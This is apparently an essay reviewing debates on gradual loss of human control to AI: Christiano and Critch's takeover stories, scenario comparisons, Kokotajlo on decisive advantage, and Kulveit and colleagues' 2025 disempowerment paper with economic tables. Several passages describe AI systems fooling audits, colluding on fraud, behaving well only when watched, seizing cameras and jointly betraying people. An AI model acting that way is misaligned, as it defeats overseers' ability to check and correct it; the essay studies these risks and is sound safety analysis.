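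Christiano seems to have agreed about the level. In April 2021, prompted by Critch's essay, he posted a similar story, *Another (outer) alignment failure story*. In it, people can no longer understand what automated factories, armies and investment funds are doing, so they judge them by results. They respond to each fraud by adding more cameras and audits. Eventually the machines seize the cameras and data centres, so the reports stay perfect while people are dead or powerless. Getting from a "kind-of-weird world" to the end takes roughly three years. Christiano wrote that the story would be much scarier in a much faster takeoff and significantly less scary in a much slower one, mostly because people would have time to solve the problems.

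### Would aligned companies do this?

Christiano said that every machine in his own story was misaligned, and in the comments under Critch's essay he argued that the same was true of the production web. Critch had written that each company's objective was roughly to maximise production, and Christiano asked why any company would have that goal if its AI were aligned with its shareholders. A company with aligned AI would also automate, trade quickly and invest heavily, but it would eventually use the proceeds for things its owners wanted. He asked at what point it would act against them. If oxygen were running out, he argued, its AI should work as hard to protect the supply as on anything else, and an aligned AI chief executive would surely warn the board.

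Critch replied that alignment is a matter of degree, and that competition can weaken it. In his scenario, the board at first meets regularly with the AI chief executive and corrects its decisions. These meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to manage with fewer. The AI warns that its decisions will match the board's wishes less well, but the board tells it to go ahead anyway. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but they can't agree to stop, partly because competition law discourages agreements between rivals.

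He also warned against treating an almost perfectly aligned system as if it were perfectly aligned. For example, 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero. This arithmetic supports his warning only if small errors accumulate and nobody corrects them.

Christiano was not persuaded. He saw two standard examples of misalignment here: an AI that keeps the board happy from day to day while drifting away from what the board really wants, and an AI that behaves well only when somebody can check. He thought alignment research exists to prevent both.

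They also disagreed about how much of an advantage a company gains by ignoring people. Christiano thought it was tiny. If everyone else saves 99 percent of their income and he saves 95 percent, he wrote, his share of the world's wealth falls by only about half while the economy grows 10,000-fold. A simple model gives an even smaller loss. If wealth grows in proportion to the fraction of income that its owner reinvests, the part of the original share that remains is

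G^(c/s − 1)

Here G is how many times larger the economy becomes, c is the fraction this person saves and s is the fraction everyone else saves. Christiano's numbers give 0.69, a loss of about 31 percent.

The result depends heavily on the savings rate. People who saved only half their income would keep about a third of their share after tenfold growth, and about 1 percent after 10,000-fold growth. Critch accepted that supporting people costs little in the long run, but thought the advantage of ignoring them could be large early on. The formula gives him some support, because most households today spend most of what they earn. As people got richer, they could live well on a smaller fraction of their income, and Christiano's numbers would become more realistic, but the share they ended up with would still depend on how much they had already lost.

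Critch's other explanation was that the parts of each society devoted to production might cooperate with each other better than the societies themselves do. Christiano asked for an example. An American manufacturer that gave its best ideas to Chinese competitors would lose out to one that sold them, so competition should eliminate such generosity. Critch suggested that two automated monopolies might charge each other less if both benefited. But that is an ordinary bargain, and it doesn't explain why machines indifferent to people would be better at striking one than machines working for people.

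Carl Shulman, who had argued with Christiano about robot armies in 2019, agreed with him this time. He argued that the United States, its NATO allies, Japan and China made up roughly 40 percent of the world economy, and that their governments had regulated companies and invaded small countries over far less than human extinction. If their AI advisers were honest, they would warn leaders that the leaders too were going to die, and a handful of governments could then force a slowdown. Shulman added that this might change if AI let small companies or countries match the great powers before those powers could stop them. Wide diffusion would therefore weaken his objection.

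Christiano has the stronger argument about the stories as Critch wrote them. The companies' real objectives are opaque networks of parameters, tuned for productive business practices, and no shareholder would choose to run out of oxygen. Critch adds a believable account of why boards would install such systems and then stop supervising them. His account requires that keeping AI aligned slows a company down, that speed matters a lot early on, and that rivals can't agree to give it up. Christiano's position requires AI that stays honest when nobody is checking, with drawbacks small enough for a company under pressure to accept, and people who act on its warnings.

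Another commenter suggested that they were really disagreeing about how much work the check-ins took. If a small team could fix a system in a couple of days, it was only slightly misaligned, and a company that skipped the check was mainly responding to competition. But if fixing the system took a large fraction of the effort spent training it, it was badly misaligned from the start.

Christiano's question also covers only shareholders, and someone who owns no shares could lose everything to a company that served its owners faithfully. In 2025 and 2026, researchers returned to the question of whether aligned AI would be enough. Christiano still worries about how developers train individual systems. In September 2026, he put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control at 4 percent over one year and 15 percent over three, partly because companies train AI agents to get as much reward as they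 can.

### Critch's later versions

In *TASRA*, Critch and Russell (2023) sorted large-scale harms from AI into six types by who is responsible and whether they meant to cause harm. They put the production web in the first type, "diffusion of responsibility", where no single group is accountable. Their real-world example is the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading programs from many companies interacted and wiped more than $1 trillion off the US stock market in minutes. People later reversed the damage.

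In this version, the companies want some mixture of profit, size, market share and status, instead of simply maximising production. Their AI learned these goals by imitating human executives. This partly answers Christiano's question about where the goal comes from, although he could still say that a system that copies executives is misaligned with shareholders. The ending is less certain too. People have to decide when and how to shut the web down physically, and even the best case brings decades of economic disruption and possibly famine.

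Critch and Russell also argued that because nobody in particular is at fault, auditing companies one at a time could miss the problem. Some institution would therefore have to monitor how automated systems interact worldwide and regularly assess whether people could still shut down or redirect the automated economy.

By October 2024, Critch had a different explanation for why people would let this happen. In *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, he predicted that between 1 and 10 percent of people would willingly accept the replacement of humanity by machines, and would gain power as the replacement progressed. Some would be selfish or shortsighted, while others would dislike humanity or see AI as its children. He based this on conversations with hundreds of colleagues, and thought more than 1 percent of them felt this way. He expected industries that serve machines,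 such as mining and construction, to grow at the expense of industries that serve people, such as healthcare and farming.

This avoids Christiano's objection, since the AI could be perfectly obedient to the people using it. But it needs a reason why everyone else would let them win. One reader of the 2024 post commented that people who would strongly oppose extinction hold most of the world's economic and political power. The reader thought these people were more likely to fail because they couldn't agree that extinction was coming, and that AI might help them agree.

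At the time, Critch put the chance that humanity would not survive the development of AI at 85 percent. He gave 35 percent to losing control of one of the first systems with general human-level ability, mostly before 2030. The other 50 percent, the figure that Kulveit and colleagues quote, was for the gradual path, with the last people dying in the 2040s. Another reader objected that technology powerful enough to cause the first disaster would leave no time for the second. Critch replied that the two figures don't overlap, because the 50 percent covers only worlds that survive the first danger. About 77 percent of those worlds would be lost gradually.

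The gradual path accounts for about 59 percent of the two figures' total. In his 2021 exchange with Shulman, Critch had put the chance of extinction through several societies slowly giving up control of their technology at at least 10 percent, and the chance of a takeover by a single power at no more than about 3 percent. That made the gradual share at least 77 percent. The categories and dates don't match exactly, but over those three years his estimate of the gradual danger rose about fivefold while its share of the total seems to have fallen. He also thought in 2024 that general human-level AI was coming "soon, and quickly", and he gave no separate figures for slow and fast takeoffs.

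## 2021 and 2022: what slow and fast scenarios each have to assume

Critch's estimates can't show how much the speed of takeoff matters. AI safety researchers tried another approach in 2021. They took seven of the best-known stories about losing control to AI and asked what would have to be true for each to happen. Five were Christiano's Part I and Part II, his later story about machines that seize the cameras, and Critch's production web and flash economy. The other two end with one system in charge. In the "brain in a box", one system rapidly becomes superintelligent in a world much like today's. In a 2019 story by Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, many systems spread through the economy before one pulls ahead.

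The researchers compared the stories by speed, by how many systems end up in control, and by the kind of misalignment. In outer misalignment, developers train a system on the wrong objective and it learns that objective, as the police AI did with reported crime. In inner misalignment, the system learns some other aim, such as not being switched off, whatever objective the developers chose.

| Scenario | What happens | Speed | Systems in control | Misalignment |
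|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain in a box | One system quickly outgrows everyone | Fast | One | Outer or inner |
| Flash economy | Automated traders divide up the Earth | Fast | Several | Outer |
| Part I | Proxy goals slowly win out over human ones | Slow | Many | Outer |
| Seized cameras | Machines take over the sensors people judge them by | Slow | Many | Outer |
| Production web | Automated companies use up what people need to live | Slow | Many | Outer |
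| Part II | Influence-seeking systems gain control in a crisis | Slow | Many | Inner |
| One project pulls ahead | The leading AI defeats people and rival AI | Slow | One | Outer or inner |

Four of the five slow stories have many systems, but people chose which seven stories to write, so they are not a representative sample of possible futures. Only two of those four, Part I and the production web, stay gradual to the end without a seizure of control.

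The four slow stories with many systems also differ in how badly training goes wrong, and the worse it goes, the sooner people lose the chance to recover. In Part I, developers measure what people care about fairly well, so an AI system would struggle to do anything terrible without lowering its scores. People lose most of their control, but there may be an even chance that the systems leave some of them alive. The measures in the story of the seized cameras are easier to fool. In the production web, nobody trains the systems to win human approval, and extinction is the only likely result. The systems in Part II only have to stop people from taking back control, which they could do earlier and with less skill because they don't have to keep anything looking good.

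If this ordering is right, gradual disempowerment without extinction depends on fairly successful alignment as well as slow progress. Christiano had said much the same about Part I when he described its failures as near misses.

A survey from the same year gives a rough idea of how experts weighed these stories. Carlier, Clarke and Schuett asked leading AI safety and governance researchers to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or something comparably bad and permanent, and to divide the probability among possible causes. On average, the researchers gave 18 percent to Part I, 16 percent to Part II, 16 percent to the brain in a box, 26 percent to war and misuse together, and the rest to other causes. Part I is the closest of these to gradual disempowerment, and its 18 percent does not assume any particular speed of takeoff.

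### What replaces speed

In the brain-in-a-box story, people make only one or two decisive mistakes. Somebody builds the system, and somebody releases it, unless it escapes or talks its testers into letting it out. Nobody has time to correct these mistakes. But the system starts with no factories, money or weapons, so to defeat everyone it has to be extraordinarily good at persuasion, hacking or inventing weapons. People who doubt that any AI could take over the world from almost nothing can reasonably dismiss this story.

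The same objection doesn't rule out the slow stories, in which AI already runs the factories, moves the money and flies the drones because people put it in charge of them. It needs much less ability to keep control of these things than it would have needed to seize them, and in Part I it doesn't need to be able to fight at all. But anyone who tells a slow story has to explain why companies and governments kept installing the systems for years, even as evidence of the danger accumulated. The usual explanation is strong competition and a weak response, which keep people from stopping in time in a slow story, as speed does in a fast one.

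Nobody knows how capable an AI system would have to be for the fast scenarios to happen. Economic reasoning suggests that it would need a substantial fraction of the world's resources before it could beat everyone else, but history suggests that it might need far less. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico with a tiny fraction of the region's people and wealth, and within about three years he ruled it. Local allies and smallpox helped him, though, so his example doesn't show that a small force can win alone.

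The slow stories differ in how much competition they require. Part I needs a moderate amount, since few disasters happen and people can honestly disagree about whether anything is wrong. The production web needs much more, because people are fairly obviously losing control. Part II probably needs very strong competition too, since influence-seeking systems are likely to do visible harm before the final collapse. Part I requires relatively little competition for a slow story with many systems, and it assumes the least about the AI. It is therefore easier to believe than the others, at least for someone who accepts that alignment could go fairly well and still fall short.

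Whether competition could be strong enough depends partly on which earlier technology AI resembles. The United States and the Soviet Union didn't use nuclear weapons in every war where they would have had an advantage. Everyone had seen what the bombs did, and retaliation would have followed within hours. Burning fossil fuels benefited the user immediately, but the damage came decades later and fell on everybody. No country stopped industrialising when the first plausible evidence of climate change appeared in the 1960s.

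Gradual disempowerment looks more like the second case. A bank that automates its trading makes more money this year, and the influence people lose as a result is spread across society over many years. An AI system that attacked a city would be more like a bomb, and people would probably respond much more forcefully.

How much human failure a slow scenario has to assume also depends on how long the takeoff lasts. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, a blog post by Scott Alexander, describes the researcher Tom Davidson's model, in which progress is gradual throughout. AI goes from being able to do 20 percent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years, and becomes significantly superhuman within another year. A legislature that needs three years to draft, pass and enforce a law could work at its normal pace and still be too late. A failure to act is therefore much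 easier to explain in a three-year takeoff than in a thirty-year one.

In *Thomas Larsen's Shortform*, Larsen objects that people who talk about slow takeoff often bring in other assumptions, such as that the public will have recognised the danger or that alignment will be much easier. He would rather ask how much time will separate particular milestones, such as the automation of coding and of the whole economy. One reader replied that this would replace a real disagreement, about whether progress is smooth or sudden, with shallow forecasting of dates. Both have a point, since smooth progress gives people a chance to respond, but anyone who counts on a good response has to argue for it separately.

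### Repairs that work for a while

Whether people can correct AI by trial and error matters a great deal in a slow takeoff but hardly at all in a fast one, where they don't get a second try. Even in a slow takeoff, better repairs don't always mean a better outcome. If people can repair every fault as it appears, they end up with safe AI. If repairs never work, accidents visibly get worse, and people may stop deploying AI until somebody understands the problem. The worst case could be in between, where repairs work on weak systems and fail on strong ones, because each successful repair gives people a reason to hand more over to AI.

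Suppose the AI running an automated factory colludes with the AI auditors that value its output, and reports high earnings on goods it never sold. Investigators discover the fraud, install better sensors and penalise collusion in training. The next year's accounts are honest, so the owners let the AI run three more factories. They have learned only that this particular fraud no longer benefits the AI, but they have probably concluded that the AI is trustworthy.

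People may not get a warning like this. If the factory's AI and the auditors' AI can work out that investigators would eventually catch them, they may behave honestly until they are powerful enough that being caught no longer matters. Early accidents could also leave people less able to respond. AI advisers might mislead a government into terrible decisions and destroy public trust in it, or malfunctioning weapons might damage the infrastructure needed for a recovery. A series of medium-sized disasters could then make the next one harder to stop, instead of persuading people to prevent it.

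This is a reason to doubt the hope Cotton-Barratt and Ord had expressed that a slow takeoff would alarm people into action. People might be more alarmed by AI that nobody could fix than by AI that engineers kept fixing until they no longer could.

### A larger share of a smaller risk

The commenter under Critch's essay who expected failures involving many systems to dominate in a slow takeoff gave a reason that fits this trade-off. Many systems might go wrong at one sudden moment in a fast takeoff, but in a slow one people would have to keep missing opportunities to shut them down over several years. He knew of no exact historical parallel for that much failure, though he thought the response to Covid and the lead-up to the Second World War came close. Slower progress should therefore reduce the risk from many systems too, but he thought the risk from a single system would become minimal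 if takeoff were slow enough.

Some invented numbers show what this would mean:

| | Fast takeoff | Slow takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a single system ends human control | 30% | 5% |
| Chance that many systems do | 15% | 12% |
| Total | 45% | 17% |
| Share of the total due to many systems | 33% | 71% |

Failures involving many systems make up more than twice as large a share of the total risk in a slow takeoff as in a fast one, but their probability falls from 15 to 12 percent. Someone directing safety work in a slow takeoff should put most of it into these failures, but should still prefer a slow takeoff to a fast one.

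The table assumes that many systems together end human control in 12 worlds out of 100 in a slow takeoff, compared with 15 in a fast one. The slow figure could be higher than the fast one even if slow progress made nothing more dangerous. In the fast column, a single system ends human control in 30 worlds out of 100, and many systems do so in 15 of the remaining 70, or about 21 percent of them. In the slow column, 95 worlds get past the first danger, and losing 21 percent of those would raise the slow figure to about 20. It stays below 15 only if slow progress cuts the risk in the surviving worlds by more than about a quarter, and the table assumes a cut of about 40 percent. Critch's 2024 figure for the gradual path was also conditional on surviving the first danger.

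The surviving worlds might also become more dangerous. *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* compares the danger in a fast takeoff to starting CERN's particle collider or setting off the first atomic bomb, where people could argue about whether to cross one clear threshold. When capabilities increase slowly, researchers seem more likely to take each small step without carefully weighing the risk. The post describes its examples as very limited, and both projects went ahead, so they are better evidence that people will examine a sudden danger than that they will stop it.

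Time might also bring in more competitors. According to *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, the field gets easier to enter over time, more laboratories catch up, and others split off from existing ones. Later entrants may be less cautious than the current leaders. This is mainly an argument against a long wait before takeoff, but the same could happen during a takeoff lasting several years. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch argues that factories designed to build more factories are more likely with many actors than with one, because competition favours whoever produces fastest.

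By contrast, *The Polarity Problem*, a draft paper, suggests that a future with several superintelligences is likely to be safer than a future with one, because people are less likely to be disempowered. This is consistent with the fall in total risk in the table. But it doesn't show whether people are more likely to lose control gradually in a slow takeoff than in a fast one, because most of the added safety could come from not having a single dominant system.

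The level of risk rises only if wide deployment and competition add more risk than the extra time for repairs, laws and agreements removes, after allowing for the additional worlds that survive long enough to face the danger. No one had measured either effect in 2021, and their sizes can't be estimated from the seven stories.

People who are unsure about the speed also have to average over both columns. Alexander reported in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* that Christiano, then the leading defender of the gradual view, still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance. With those odds and the invented figures above, the overall chance of losing control to a single system is 13.3 percent, about the same as the 13 percent chance of losing it to many, even though a slow takeoff is twice as likely as a fast one.

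Any estimate of the share also depends on what people count. Larsen thinks "gradual disempowerment" lumps together dangers that need very different solutions. In some versions, the AI isn't really acting for people. In others it is, but competition uses up everything it could have given them or fatally damages the environment early on. Someone who counts all of these will get a larger share than someone who counts only Part I.

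### Whether rivals would keep up

The table also assumes that slow progress leaves many systems in the race, but Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that it might not. He thought a country thirty years ahead in technology probably could have conquered the world during and after the Industrial Revolution, though not for much of earlier history, because weapons had begun to go out of date so quickly. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. If AI brings similar change 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of four months to three years might be enough. Leads of that length are fairly common in technology, and he put the chance that one project could gain a decisive strategic advantage in such a takeoff at 30 percent or more.

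He also explained why no country managed this in the nineteenth century. Britain tried to keep its industrial technology at home, but spies and entrepreneurs had an entire economy to copy from and decades to do it. A single AI company would have to keep its secrets for only a few years, or perhaps months.

Kokotajlo later found a mistake in this argument. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, where DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage, he explains that he had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. He compares two projects to identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. This represents projects that rely entirely on their own discoveries. If 90 percent of the leader's new ideas come from public research, the effect is like a strong wind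 pushing both cars, so the distance grows only slightly and the gap in time shrinks dramatically.

Suppose the leader has 10 secret ideas and its rival can acquire 10 new ideas a year, so the rival needs a year to catch up. If general progress makes the rival ten times faster and the leader still has 10 secrets, catching up takes about five weeks. The leader may gain ten times as much from each week of its lead, but it has only a tenth as many weeks, so it is no closer to dominating anyone.

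A leader could avoid this by doing much of the research itself. Kokotajlo thought that doing 30 percent of the strategically important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be enough to give one company a decisive advantage. Ord's argument that AI-designed successors can widen the leader's advantage applies here because a laboratory whose own AI makes most of its discoveries gets less of its progress from public research.

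Christiano had objected to the original argument because a company that kept its inventions to itself would earn less than companies that sold theirs, so it would have less money for computers and fall behind. This objection is weaker for AI than for many products, since a company can sell the use of a model without revealing how it works. Christiano accepted that a major country might pull ahead and eventually win a war easily. Kokotajlo replied that a company wouldn't have to fight the US government if it could gain control of it, for example through lobbying and activism made more effective by AI.

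Commenters on the review suggested that the leader might also benefit because research could speed up much more than leaks and spying, which still depend on people. Kokotajlo agreed that this difference made a decisive advantage more likely than in past technological revolutions, but he wasn't sure it would outweigh the shrinking of the lead.

His revised view was that a decisive advantage becomes less likely the more widely a takeoff is distributed. This supports the claim that a slow, widely spread takeoff favours gradual disempowerment, but more because it is widely spread than because it is slow. A slow takeoff could still leave a third of the important research in one building. The leader might not even need to be far ahead if its AI found one exceptional weakness to exploit, such as a way of manipulating people that nobody knew how to resist.

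### Many copies of a few models

Even if rivals keep up, their AI systems may be similar. Training an advanced model costs far more than running it, so a developer that has trained one can afford to run a huge number of copies. Most firms will find it cheaper to license a model than to train their own. Those that train their own have good reason to imitate a method that has already worked, because a failed attempt wastes so much money. If developers use one model to help build the next, the new model may inherit its faults.

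Some AI safety researchers have therefore expected advanced systems to be similarly aligned, so that either nearly all would be trustworthy or nearly all would not. In the bad case, people would have no trustworthy AI to help them against the rest. Systems with the same aims could cooperate easily, wait until they were almost certain to succeed, and then turn on people at the same time. A slow takeoff with hundreds of competing firms could then end in a sudden takeover with little warning.

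Critics of this idea pointed out that companies adapt the same model to different tasks with different data, and thought this could produce systems with different aims. Its defenders replied that once a model is general enough, such adaptation mostly affects which task it does and doesn't change whether it is trying to help. Experiments with neural networks give the defenders a little support. Beyond a certain size, larger networks trained separately on the same task tend to make more similar predictions. But networks can give the same answers on a test and still behave differently in situations the test didn't cover.

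The critics also doubted that similar systems would cooperate so smoothly. Human brains are very similar, yet people still fight wars, and even exact copies can come into conflict if each wants resources for itself. The critics also expected some warning before a betrayal. Before AI systems can plan a successful betrayal together, some of them should be able to plan only a bad one, and people would catch them. This seems right if ability grows smoothly, but it is less reassuring if developers treat the failed attempt as just another fault to repair.

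Similar models wouldn't remove the competition that drives gradual disempowerment. Two banks that license the same model still compete for customers, and each can still gain by letting the model make more decisions. If the shared models are reasonably well aligned, a joint betrayal is unlikely but the gradual danger remains, at least if Kulveit and colleagues are right that people can lose influence while every AI follows its instructions. If the models are badly aligned, the gradual handover may be how they gain enough power to betray people together. Kokotajlo had moved towards this second possibility by the time he reviewed his argument. He thought the most plausible disaster might be a version of Christiano's Part II, and compared it to a coup in which AI systems form a coalition against the people in charge.

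### No locus of control

In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Alexander argued that if takeoff is slow, it will be obvious that something enormous is happening before the situation becomes desperate. People can test AI that is slightly less capable than humans, involve governments, and learn from mistakes. But ordinary political and economic competition will decide most of the outcome. There will be many opportunities to change things and "no real locus of control" from which to do it.

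In a fast takeoff, experts might still be saying that AI capable of transforming the world is thirty years away when somebody builds it, and alignment methods would have to work without any practice. But whoever built it would have complete control over the process, so a sufficiently careful developer could do everything right without persuading a legislature or a competitor. Alexander concluded that the slower people expect takeoff to be, the less they should try to perfect every technical detail in advance and the more they should work on being able to steer governments and companies.

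He made an exception for a few big actors, such as the American and Chinese governments and perhaps companies the size of Google. Shulman had relied on much the same exception to argue that a handful of governments could force a slowdown. The exception applies only while their leaders can still expect people or machines to carry out their orders.

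## 2025: how people lose influence over the economy and the state

Leaders have always needed people to carry out their orders, which gives soldiers, clerks and taxpayers some influence over them. In January 2025, Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas, Nora Ammann, Deger Turan, David Krueger and David Duvenaud argued that AI could remove this influence without anybody intending it. A shorter version of their paper, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, appeared that July at ICML, a leading machine learning conference. It is a position paper, so it argues for a view and reports no experiments.

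Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well at present, but that nothing guarantees they will continue to. In their account, these systems serve people partly because people deliberately steer them and partly because they depend on human work and thought. If the systems need less human work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken. Where harmful behaviour is already rewarded, as with addictive products, they expect that AI will probably be better at it than people are. They also argue that problems in one system spread to the others, for example when rich companies buy political influence. If all the systems move far enough away from serving people, the paper concludes, people become disempowered and may not even be able to feed themselves.

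### Explicit control and implicit alignment

People exert explicit control when they set out to change what an institution does, for example by voting, striking, boycotting a company or refusing to work in an industry they dislike. Implicit alignment requires no such intention. Someone in a rich city can buy coffee every morning because farmers, lorry drivers and baristas want wages, and because the buyer has wages to spend.

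Votes and economic incentives often push a government towards the same policy. It may build schools because parents vote for them, and also because educated workers pay more tax. If AI did most of the work, parents could still vote for schools, but the government would gain much less tax revenue from educating workers.

Explicit control also depends on implicit alignment more than it seems to. A strike works only if the employer needs the strikers, and a boycott works only if customers have money to withhold, which most of them earn by working. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that even in democracies, a government's dependence on its citizens may matter more than elections do, because it can't collect taxes or keep order unless most people cooperate.

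Retired people are a partial counterexample. They do little paid work and don't serve in armies, yet governments in rich democracies spend heavily on them, partly because they vote. But they also have working relatives, and most workers expect to retire, so votes aren't their only protection.

### Why firms would hand over decisions

Earlier machines usually took over narrow tasks and left people to do the rest. A calculator does arithmetic, but somebody has to know which sum to do. Kulveit and colleagues think AI may eventually do the rest too, so workers displaced from one task would have no harder task to move into. They give four reasons why firms would adopt AI.

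Competition is the most familiar way people lose influence. Like Critch's steel company, an insurer that has people check every claim would lose customers to a rival that lets AI decide. Investors would also prefer to fund the rival because it can expand faster. Training another claims assessor takes years, but the rival can run a thousand more copies of its AI as soon as it has the computers.

Regulation and tax can favour machines too. Employers have to obey minimum wage and safety laws and pay social security contributions for their workers, but few similar costs apply to AI. Tax systems also treat AI models as capital, which governments generally tax less than labour (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026, *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*). Suppose an insurer pays an assessor £40,000 plus £6,000 in employer's taxes, and AI can do the same work for £43,000. The insurer saves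 £3,000 by choosing the AI, even though the assessor is cheaper before tax.

Kulveit and colleagues call the remaining reason anticipatory disinvestment. If students think AI will soon assess insurance claims, they study something else, and insurers stop paying to train assessors. A few years later, insurers can't find good assessors, so they buy the AI, even if it is no better than the assessors used to be.

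Jedlička criticises the paper for ignoring how people's beliefs about a technology affect what happens, as when a sound bank fails because its customers expect it to. His criticism is too broad, because the paper does include one such effect, anticipatory disinvestment. But he is right that expectations could also work against disempowerment, if people organise against AI because they fear what is coming.

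### What Americans earn and spend

Kulveit and colleagues describe the modern economy as mainly people producing things for other people. As evidence, they note that in the United States consumer spending is about 70 percent of GDP and workers' pay is about 60 percent, a share they call remarkably stable for over a century.

The consumer figure is about right for recent decades. *Shares of gross domestic product*, a table in the St. Louis Fed's FRED database, puts it at 67.9 percent in 2024. But it stayed close to 60 percent from the early 1950s to about 1980, and it fell to 48.4 percent in 1944, the lowest in a series that starts in 1929. The government was fighting a world war that year and had rarely needed its people more, so a low consumer share doesn't necessarily mean that a state can do without its citizens.

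The labour share, the part of output paid to workers, has been less stable than the paper suggests. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), it was 53.0 percent in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Phillips (2026), in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, puts the peak at 66.2 percent in late 1960. The series covers only businesses outside farming, about three-quarters of the economy, so it isn't directly comparable with the paper's 60 percent, but a fall of 13 points is still large.

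It is weak evidence about AI, though, because most of the fall came earlier. The labour share has mostly stayed between 54 and 57 percent since 2010. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026) attributes the long decline at first to globalisation and older kinds of automation, and later to "superstar" firms that dominate their industries.

Kulveit and colleagues expect a falling labour share to reduce what households can spend unless governments redistribute far more than they ever have. But from 1960 to 2024, consumer spending rose from 61 to 68 percent of GDP even as the labour share fell. Households presumably made up the difference from investments, government payments and borrowing, which they might not be able to do if the labour share fell to 20 percent.

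### Wages that rise before they collapse

Pay can rise while the labour share falls. If the share drops from 60 to 50 percent while output per worker rises by half, the average worker earns 25 percent more. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) estimates that the labour share in twelve industrialised economies is above the level that would maximise wages, so technology that reduced it would raise pay. This result assumes competitive markets.

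Kulveit and colleagues also expect wages to rise at first. They sketch a simple model, inspired by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks to zero over a fixed period. In this model, wages grow for a while and then collapse before automation is complete.

Imagine an accounting firm with a hundred accountants. AI takes over the bookkeeping, so each accountant can advise three times as many clients, and the firm pays more to keep them. Later, AI gives most of the advice as well, and the only job left for people is signing the accounts, which takes five of them. The other ninety-five would accept less money for one of those jobs, so pay collapses even though AI still can't do everything.

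If the model is right, pay could rise for years until shortly before workers lose most of their bargaining power. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, American productivity rose 2.1 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, and hourly pay rose 1.0 percent after inflation. The early years in the model might look like this, but so might an economy in which AI had made little difference.

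### Relative and absolute disempowerment

In relative disempowerment, people stay well off but control less and less of the economy. Suppose that over several decades the economy grows fiftyfold, while a family's income doubles thanks to investments and a government basic income. The family lives better, but its share of the economy has fallen to a twenty-fifth of what it was. Most firms now serve other AI-run firms, and the family's choices hardly affect what they build.

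In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy is rich by standard measures. Suppose a family spends 30 percent of its income on food, housing and heating. Its income then doubles, but AI-run firms bid up the price of land and energy until those basics cost ten times as much. Buying the same amounts would take one and a half times the family's new income, even though films, games and AI companions might be almost free.

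Much depends on who owns the AI and the land. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that owning capital would protect people for long, and cite an example from Beren Millidge, who writes about AI: English landowners were rich and powerful at the start of the Industrial Revolution but lost power to entrepreneurs. Most of them remained comfortable, so the example is better evidence for relative disempowerment than for absolute disempowerment.

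Kulveit and colleagues also think AI systems may end up with much of the power that people lose. The systems would work too quickly and on too large a scale for anyone to supervise closely, and some might effectively own themselves. Christiano's 2021 question applies here too, because a system that really served its owners would spend its earnings on what they wanted.

*Gradual Disempowerment* cites Kasirzadeh's earlier work on "accumulative" risk. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, she objects to Ord's 2020 description of an existential catastrophe as a single decisive event. That description would exclude a permanent loss of control with no decisive moment. The harms that build up in her scenario, such as manipulation, surveillance and cyberattacks, would still be easier to notice than relative disempowerment.

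### Three ties between a state and its citizens

Even a government that wanted to ignore its people would need them to pay taxes, serve in the police and army, and run the legal system. Kulveit and colleagues draw on the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that this need helped make states more responsive. Rulers who wanted skilled workers and willing soldiers had reason to provide schools and extend political rights. Kulveit and colleagues write that autocratic governments' investment in education in South Korea and Taiwan helped bring about democracy two generations later.

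If AI earns most of the income that a government taxes, the government depends less on its people for revenue. Its budget then benefits more from data centres than from schools and clinics.

The security forces restrain a government in two ways. It can't badly mistreat the people it recruits its soldiers from, because they might overthrow it or let someone else do so. Individual soldiers and police officers can also refuse an order to shoot. Autonomous weapons would weaken both restraints, and AI surveillance might let a government break up a protest before it started.

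People write laws, interpret them and decide how strictly to apply them. A benefits officer may accept a form that arrives a day late because the applicant was in hospital. If AI takes over such decisions, the applicant loses whatever protection the officer's judgement gave. If AI also drafts the laws, they may become so complicated that nobody can challenge a decision without using AI.

Governments would have reasons to automate all this work. AI would be cheaper and faster than human officials, and a country that didn't use it might fall behind its rivals. If the government could control the AI, it also wouldn't take bribes, build up a following or resign on principle. Better alignment could therefore make this part of the problem worse, because soldiers restrain governments by sometimes refusing orders, and machines that reliably obeyed would remove that restraint.

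Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative version, crime and petty corruption might fall, public services might improve, and elections could continue, with politicians asking AI what laws to pass and how to write them. In the absolute version, the state would mainly try to preserve itself and would treat its own citizens as a security risk.

### A worked example of the tax tie

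Suppose a government taxes wages at 30 percent and income from capital at 20 percent. GDP starts at 100, and AI reduces the labour share from 60 to 20 percent.

| | Before | Labour share falls | Labour share falls and GDP doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Wages | 60 | 20 | 40 |
| Capital income | 40 | 80 | 160 |
| Tax on wages | 18 | 6 | 12 |
| Tax on capital income | 8 | 16 | 32 |
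| Total revenue | 26 | 22 | 44 |
| Wage tax as a share of revenue | 69% | 27% | 27% |

If GDP stays the same, the government is poorer and has good reason to want people back in work. If GDP grows by about 18 percent, its revenue returns to the original level. If GDP doubles, its revenue rises by 69 percent and it needs workers less, because it could lose all its wage tax and still collect more than it did at the start.

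Higher taxes on wages couldn't restore the old balance. Irwin and colleagues use a formula from the economists Korinek and Lockwood for the most that a government can raise from labour taxes, as a fraction of GDP:

(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

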